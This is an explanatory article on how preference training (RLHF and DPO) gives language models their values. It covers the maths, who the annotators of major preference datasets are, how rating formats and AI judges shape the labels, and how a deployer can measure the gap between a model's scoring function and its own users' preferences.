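# Whose preferences a preference-trained AI model reflects, and how a deployer can choose or check the scoring function

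## How preference training gives a model its values

In preference training, developers adjust an AI language model using comparisons between its answers. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns language and facts by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, and usually after the model has been trained to imitate example answers. A pretrained model can continue a text in many styles and from many points of view. Preference training makes some of those continuations more likely and others less likely, so the people who supply the comparisons influence how the finished model answers everyone else. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect and use feedback without bias where preferences are highly subjective.

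*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer says the user will be fine, recommends some practice and a night's sleep, and adds "stop overthinking it". Another calls the situation stressful, suggests a single run-through and picking the one or two points that matter most, and then says it is fine to rest. Neither answer contains a mistake. Some people would find the first bracing and the second cloying, and others would find the first cold.

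Suppose an annotator, a person who labels answers, picks the warm one. The developer records the prompt, both answers and which one the annotator chose, but not why or how close the choice was. A preference dataset contains many thousands of such records. Training on this record makes warm answers more likely on this prompt and, because neural networks generalise, on other messages from anxious people that no annotator read.

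### From labels to scores

Developers use two main routes from labels to a changed model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labels with no separate reward model. Both usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins. For a prompt $x$, answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$,

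$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the warm answer scores 1.35 and the blunt one 0.50, the difference is 0.85 and the formula gives the warm answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Equal scores would give each answer a 50% chance.

In training, the developer looks for scores that make the recorded wins probable, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Suppose 100 annotators judge the panic prompt, with 70 choosing the warm answer and 30 the blunt one. When the warm answer's score is 0.85 higher, each warm label pushes the difference up in proportion to 0.30, the probability the formula still gives to the blunt answer, and each blunt label pushes it down in proportion to 0.70. The difference stays at 0.85 because 70 × 0.30 equals 30 × 0.70.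 The score therefore reflects how often annotators chose an answer, not how much the choice mattered to them. If the pair has only one label, the formula puts no limit on the difference, so the limit has to come from labels on similar prompts.

Adding 5 to the scores of two answers to the same prompt would change nothing, since only the difference between them matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two scoring functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same trained model. A score of 3 is therefore uninformative on its own, and so is the fact that one prompt's answers score higher than another's. Anyone checking a reward model's values has to compare the scores of different answers to the same prompt.

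### The first route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3, using a recipe that later work copied. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs of answers, and the researchers used all the pairs to train a reward model. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

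For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised or lowered the probability of similar answers. Nobody read these answers for training, so the policy learned from any mistakes the reward model made about its annotators' preferences.

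The effect was large. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

If the policy chased the score alone, it could wander off to strange answers of a kind the reward model had never met and scored badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before preference training:

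$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point. Notation varies. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), for example, uses the inverse, $\eta=1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty.

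This objective has an exact solution. Writing out the penalty turns the quantity to maximise into the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Divide by $\beta$, flip the sign and take $r/\beta$ inside the logarithm, and the task for each prompt becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,e^{r(x,\cdot)/\beta}\Big)-\log Z(x),$$

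where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. Hence

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007. Researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

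Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can answer the panic prompt only warmly or bluntly. If the reference model gave each answer half the time, a score difference of 0.85 in favor of warmth with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of a warm answer by $e^{0.85}\approx 2.34$, so the tuned model answers warmly 70% of the time, the same share as among the annotators. Halving $\beta$ raises that share to 85%. If the reference model had instead been blunt 80% of the time, the tuned model would answer warmly only 37% of the time at $\beta=1$, even though the reward model still scores the warm answer higher. The result therefore depends on the labels, the starting model and the value of $\beta$, which an engineer often picks for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. These percentages describe the optimum of the training objective, which a real training run only approximates and may fall well short of.

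### The second route: training on the labels directly

DPO exploits the fact that the solution can be turned around. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy, the reference model and the labels:

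$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones, with most weight on the pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. On the 70–30 labels with $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when the policy's odds of warmth are 2.34 times the reference model's, which is also the result of the first route.

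A DPO-trained model still has a scoring function, if that term covers whatever ranks a model's answers during training. It is the implicit score $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and computing it requires both the tuned model $\pi$ and its reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The two methods are equivalent in theory but differ somewhat in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as RLHF. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, though many developers keep DPO because it is much simpler. The difference probably arises in part because DPO learns from answers collected beforehand, often from other models, while reinforcement learning scores new answers from the model being trained. Lambert also describes a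 side effect in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, but lowers the rejected answer's more. The lost probability shifts to other answers, which may include ones that no annotator compared.

### Preference scores beside checks and written criteria

Developers now also train models on signals other than preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it, and developers use the result as the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such checks avoid costly and noisy human judgement but need a ground-truth answer. The panic prompt has no such answer. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert describes, trains on about a million preference pairs and then uses reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

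A newer option is the rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the verdicts into one number. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models. It used simple rules or tests where they sufficed. For everything else, it had the model being trained grade answers under rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations.

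These changes move the value judgements without removing them. A rubric line requiring the answer to acknowledge the user's distress determines which answer to the panic prompt is favoured as firmly as an annotator's click does, but anyone can read the rubric line. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque. Even when a task is checkable, someone has to decide how much to reward correctness against style or length, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. The penalised objective works the same way wherever $r$ comes from.

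### Where values enter

Several steps separate the people whose judgement is supposed to count from the finished model, and each can change the outcome on the panic prompt. The first is the choice of annotators, since a different hundred might have split 40–60. The choice of answers to compare also matters, because if both had been warm, no label could have taught bluntness. A developer may hand the labelling to an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in a person's place, perhaps under written principles. Aggregation, the merging of judgements from people who disagree, turned 70 votes and 30 votes into a single score difference of 0.85. The base model, from which the developer initialises the reward model, affects scores on all the prompts that nobody labelled. In the last step, optimisation, $\beta$ and the reference model determine how far a difference in score becomes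 a difference in behaviour.

A deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use for particular users, cares how closely the scoring function matches the preferences of the people it wants to serve, the target group. The gap is the disagreement between the scoring function and the target group on the deployer's own prompts. The simplest measure of it is the share of answer pairs that the scoring function and the group rank in opposite order. When scores can be converted into probabilities, a finer measure is the average difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who prefer an answer.

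Suppose a reward model gives the warm answer a 70% chance of being preferred. At a firm that coaches trial lawyers, only 40% of clients prefer the warm answer, so the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order and overstates the preference for warmth by 30 points. At a counselling service, 90% prefer it, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly but understates the preference by 20 points. A published accuracy figure for the reward model would reveal neither gap, because each gap depends on both the scoring function and the deployment.

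The words "own prompts" in the definition matter too. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to public collections favouring tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. InstructGPT's annotators also could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that the procedure did not guarantee a match with the preferences of any group broader than the people who had influenced the data.

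### Three kinds of deployer

How much a deployer can do about the gap depends on how it got the model. An organisation that trains its own model controls every step. It can recruit annotators from the target group, write their instructions, choose or change the reward model, and set $\beta$. It can also measure the gap before training starts, when it is easiest to correct.

An organisation that downloads an open model tuned by someone else inherits that developer's choices about which preferences to train on, but it has the weights and can train the model further on its own preferences. Some developers also publish the preference dataset or the reward model, which the deployer can test directly. If the developer used DPO and released the model from just before that stage, the deployer can compute the implicit score from the two sets of weights and check how it ranks answers to the deployer's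 own prompts.

The third kind of deployer rents a model through an API, which lets it send prompts and receive answers. It normally sees neither the scoring function nor the reference model, so it has to infer the model's values from the answers. It can write standing instructions for the model. It can also sample several answers and keep the one its own scoring function rates highest (best-of-n), but that function also reflects someone's preferences. A renter's interests may differ from its users', as Ouyang and colleagues observed of OpenAI's customers. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, while those people may not want that. Such a company has to decide whether its target group is its users or itself before it can measure any gap between that group's preferences and the model's values.

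## The people who label, their instructions and the answers they compare

Developers choose the annotators, tell them what to look for and select the answers they compare. These choices have differed greatly between developers.

### Who labelled, and under what instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, reports that OpenAI screened applicants partly by how far they agreed with its own researchers about which content was sensitive and how to rank answers. This is reasonable quality control, but it favoured applicants who shared the researchers' preferences, so some of those preferences influenced the data through the choice of labellers.

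Among the annotators who answered Ouyang and colleagues' demographic survey, 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Probably only about half of the 40 annotators answered it, since the accompanying satisfaction survey received 19 replies and 10 out of 19 is 53%. The annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7, marked specific faults such as failing to follow the instruction, and then ranked the answers. OpenAI revised their guidelines during the project. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable details for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work.

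Anthropic published its comparisons as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless". According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company invited experienced US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and found only about 63% agreement, where choosing at random would give 50%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 28 of the 115 annotators made most of the choices.

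Anthropic asked workers to pick the more helpful and honest answer or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. It also told them that "lying isn't helpful", and the researchers presume that this made their models somewhat more honest. If so, one line of the guidelines gave the models a value that the workers might not have rewarded without being told to.

By contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave participants no guidance on what a good answer is. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. They drew 300 each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and recruited the rest through 33 smaller national studies. Participants first described their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. Each then held about six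 conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

Each PRISM rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can examine whose preferences a model trained on the data would follow. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few other datasets allow this, and gives that as its reason for using PRISM in experiments on personalised tuning. However, PRISM's sample skews White, Western and educated.

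LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, does not recruit its voters. Visitors to its public website type a prompt and vote between two models' answers without being asked who they are. Kirk and colleagues describe the voters as a narrow community with many coding and other practical requests. When they ranked models by the same method on the PRISM and Arena data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some small open models did much better. The topics, the people and their incentives all differed between the two datasets, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the change in rankings.

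Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta, is the largest of these public datasets, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators were instructed to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. The pool was still unbalanced. In India 69% of annotators were men, and in the US 77% had a degree. People over 55 struggled with the labelling software and often needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the explanations of their choices. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

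| Dataset | Annotators | Recruitment | Task | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Upwork and Scale AI, with screening for agreement with OpenAI's researchers | Score from 1 to 7, then rank, under guidelines | Demographics for perhaps half the annotators |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Mechanical Turk, US only | Pick the more helpful and honest answer, or the more harmful one | Which annotator made which choice |
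| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific, with quotas by country | Rate by personal opinion | Several annotators on the same prompt |
| LMArena | Any visitor | None | Vote for the better answer | Demographics |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Labelling company, five countries | Pick by personal opinion | People who know no English |

### Whether different annotators produce a different model

Kirk and colleagues tested how much recruitment affects which model is chosen. From the US sample they repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, found the model that each group rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that was worse for the whole sample. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 White people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole but left non-White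 participants worse off, which wouldn't show in an average over everyone. Even the most popular model, shown beside three others, had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite.

Recruitment also affects the topics people raise when they write their own questions, as PRISM's participants did. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A developer who recruits a different group may get labels on different topics.

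Those groups chose among finished models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), trained new models on different people's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, with about three raters per pair.

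All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a single model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, which the researchers picked partly because it has no safety filtering. They sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. So participants saw a wider and nastier range of answers than most chatbot users do, which probably made group differences easier to find.

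Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the pairs, with little variation between the five qualities. Even one "agree" beside one "strongly agree" counted as disagreement. Individual raters also gave ratings that seem to conflict. Of the answers rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic.

Ali and colleagues fitted a regression to the ratings to separate the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity, and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had 27.9% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for sensitivity, and 27.1% higher odds for emotional awareness. (The abstract gives the 27.9% figure for emotional awareness, but the regression tables show that it is for sensitivity.) Black participants had 58% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for sensitivity,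 and 44% higher odds for emotional awareness. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than people aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness. Living in Germany rather than the US made no significant difference to ratings of any of the five qualities.

The paper presents these figures as differences in the ratings, which makes the effects sound larger than they are. For example, it says that men found answers "18% less toxic". If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men did. The researchers estimated 70 effects. Seven were significant, each with a p-value of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce about one such result. Most of the seven are probably real but modest.

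For the training experiments, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison and used DPO to tune seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the tuned models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than models trained on Black participants'.

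The last two results are odd because conservative and Black participants had been readier to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. Perhaps these participants passed answers that stricter raters would have marked down, so their ratings gave the models less information about which answers were weak. GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may also be closer to the judgments of liberal and White raters. The researchers checked those scores against two human experts on only 50 answers and found 85% agreement, which is too little evidence to rule out this second explanation. The experiment shows that training on different people's ratings produces measurably different models, but not that one group's ratings are better.

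### How the form of a rating changes the model

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the same raters' toxicity ratings before training. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the untuned models, again as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
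| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Majority voting probably did worse because it discards information about how strongly people felt and how they split. The number of ratings could explain part of the gap, since keeping every rating leaves about three per answer and majority voting leaves one, but averaging also leaves one and did nearly as well as keeping them all. The poor result for unanimous ratings is easier to explain, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the pairs, so that rule would leave only around 260 answers to learn from.

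The five-point scale beat the two-point scale by 22%, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers created the two-point ratings by converting the five-point ones. They dropped the neutral ratings, so the two-point version also had less data.

These choices affected toxicity at least as much as the choice of raters did. Swapping men's ratings for women's changed toxicity by 0.035, while reducing the scale to two points left toxicity 0.044 higher and majority voting left it 0.084 higher. The training algorithm mattered even more. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it by 0.020. The experiments measured how toxic the models were, not how closely they followed their raters, so a deployer can't use these results to tell which method best matches its target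 group.

### Values on which the answers do not differ

Even an ideal group of annotators can only choose among the answers in front of them. Suppose an answer's score has two parts, $r(x,y)=u(x,y)+w\,v(x,y)$. Here $v$ measures how religious the answer is, $w$ is how much annotators like or dislike that, and $u$ covers everything else. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores:

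$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)+w\,\big(v(x,y_1)-v(x,y_2)\big).$$

If the two answers are equally religious, the last term is zero and $w$ drops out. If this is true of every pair, all values of $w$ fit the labels equally well, and hiring more annotators, or more varied ones, will not help determine $w$. The trained model's tendency to give religious answers then comes from something else, such as the base model.

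In practice a few pairs will usually differ. With $u$ held fixed, the information that the labels provide about $w$ is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p\,(1-p)\,\big(v(x,y_1)-v(x,y_2)\big)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious answer unprompted, annotators rarely get the chance to choose it.

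To find out how common this problem is, the researchers compared what people prefer with what models write. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries that Community Alignment also covers. These people were separate from the paid annotators, and YouGov matched them to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For most prompts, the other three varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security,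 to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed the answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people leaned at least as far in both directions as the lowest model scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choice did not reliably make these answers more common.

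The 41% figure probably overstates how badly the models' answers suit people, because it leaves out every case in which someone picked Llama's default answer. People did so 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among four answers would give 25%. The researchers excluded these cases because the default answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so including it gave people two options at that end of the scale and often only one at the other. Still, many people seem content with the standard answer to an everyday question. The evidence that standard answers leave out some values is stronger than the evidence that most users miss those values.

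Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model to write all four answers together, instead of sampling them separately, and to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. By the formula above, a developer trying to learn how much people like traditional answers would get roughly four times as much information from the same number of prompts.

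The researchers then checked whether models could learn from such sets. They took PRISM's opening prompts and prepared three sets of candidate answers: separate samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that one Llama model wrote together. A GPT-4o judge labelled each set by a single value, for example by always choosing the most traditional answer, so the labels were about as clear as labels can be. After DPO training on the traditional labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a more traditional answer than its untuned version 49% of the time with the first set, 56% with PRISM's answers and 81% with the answers written together.

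The same pattern held for every combination of value, model and training method except one, in which the smaller model was shown examples of survival-oriented answers without being trained. Neither the variety of PRISM's participants nor its use of 21 models had guaranteed varied answers.

Community Alignment uses this method for its candidate answers, with a default Llama answer added in the first round of each conversation. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset also records how people split on the same choice. Every answer came from one Llama model, so the range of values is limited to what that model produces when asked for diversity. The researchers showed that the method helps with the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, but they acknowledge that other values need testing. They also told Llama to avoid politics and mental or emotional health when it drafted the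 shared prompts, so a message like the panicking presenter's would probably appear only if an annotator wrote it.

### How far demographics predict a person's choice

Recruiting annotators of the same age, sex and nationality as a deployer's users is a less useful way to approximate those users than it sounds, because people within the same group disagree widely. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 among both women and men, and in the other groups it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

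The group effects are also small. If 53% of conservatives and 47% of liberals found an answer emotionally aware, the odds would be 27% higher for conservatives, which is about the gap that Ali and colleagues measured. Someone who guessed each person's view from their politics would then be right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing blindly.

Nationality did no better on everyday prompts. In the YouGov survey, preferences varied widely within each country, but the two value dimensions did not explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because their prompts were not political, whereas the World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion. On contentious subjects, Kirk and colleagues found that even people who asked models nearly the same question preferred different answers. For example, fourteen PRISM participants, half of them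 religious, asked some version of "Does God exist?"

Attempts to predict individual ratings suggest that opinions and habits can replace much of a demographic profile. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a model that predicted how offensive particular people would find a text. It did about as well with only a person's race, views on toxic content online and social media use as it did with the full demographic profile. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) mentions an earlier model that outperformed predictions from the text alone but did not improve with demographic information. However, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that gender, race, age and politics do influence labels, especially on social topics, but warns against inferring an individual's view from their group's.

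Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' inconsistency rather than their values. *Beyond Consensus* cites a 2025 finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people choosing between two answers changed their choice that often when asked again, and each choice were an independent draw, even the best possible predictor of their choices would be right at most about 85% of the time.

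The mix of annotators can matter even when demographic traits predict individual preferences poorly. In the example above, politics is a weak predictor of any one person's judgment, but a majority of conservatives would call the answer emotionally aware and a majority of liberals would not. On close calls, a developer who recruited mostly conservatives would record a different winner from one who recruited mostly liberals. Kirk and colleagues found similar shifts when they ranked PRISM's 21 models by region. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Samples of 100 people also produced noisy rankings, so some of the movement in smaller groups may be chance. Demographic quotas can correct an obvious skew in who labels, but a deployer that wants to know what its own users prefer needs to ask many of them.

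## When another AI model supplies the labels

Asking many people is expensive, so developers often ask a model instead. In some projects an AI judge grades answers that other models wrote. In others an existing reward model scores several answers from the policy, and the developer keeps the best and the worst as a training pair. The resulting record looks the same as a record of a person's choice, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and developers usually call it preference data too.

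Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF Workflow* that labels would ideally come from a representative group of people, but that open-source developers usually can't afford this. They instead trained a reward model on ten public datasets with a total of 848,965 pairs. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 labelled 68% of those pairs.

### UltraFeedback

The largest of the ten is UltraFeedback, with 340,025 pairs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and questions designed to get models to repeat falsehoods. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow so that the answers would differ more. GPT-4 wrote most of these principles,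 using examples written by the researchers.

GPT-4 then graded the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer expresses uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. Its instructions defined each score and required a written reason. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt at once, which made its grades more consistent. In a separate request, it acted as a tutor, criticised each answer individually and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Safety was not one of the four aspects, and the researchers did not deliberately add any conversations about it. If each model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 also wrote one of the four answers on about a quarter of the prompts, and so graded its own answers.

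Many developers train on a simplified version with one pair per prompt. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the version used to train the open chatbot Zephyr-7B-β, in which the highest-scored answer is "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, is "rejected". *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives a pair graded 5 and 1 the same label as a pair graded 3 and 2.

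The simplified label also hides which aspect decided the choice. *MAPES* (2026) used the original grades to sort 37,663 pairs by the aspect with the widest gap in grades. The widest gap was in helpfulness for 38% of pairs, honesty for 30%, instruction-following for 17% and truthfulness for 15%. The paper counted ties as helpfulness, so that share is probably too high.

*Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs with other models. A general reward model not trained on UltraFeedback scored the "chosen" answer higher in 73.0% of pairs. A scorer trained only on safety labels did so in 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Most of these prompts probably raise no safety question, so the result is better evidence that the labels don't reward safety than that they penalise it, although the abstract presents it as a trade of safety for helpfulness.

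### Written principles and rubrics

The best-known early use of written principles for labelling is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022. To label harmlessness, the researchers showed a model a conversation, two answers and a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They used the probability the model gave to each option as the label, so an answer could be labelled 0.8, whereas a person's click would be recorded as 1. When the model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of only $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$, however confident the labelling model was. Human annotators still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The standard of harmlessness used in training therefore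 came from principles that Anthropic's staff chose and another model interpreted.

With a rubric, the simplest score is a weighted average, where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and the developer sets the weights $w_j$:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

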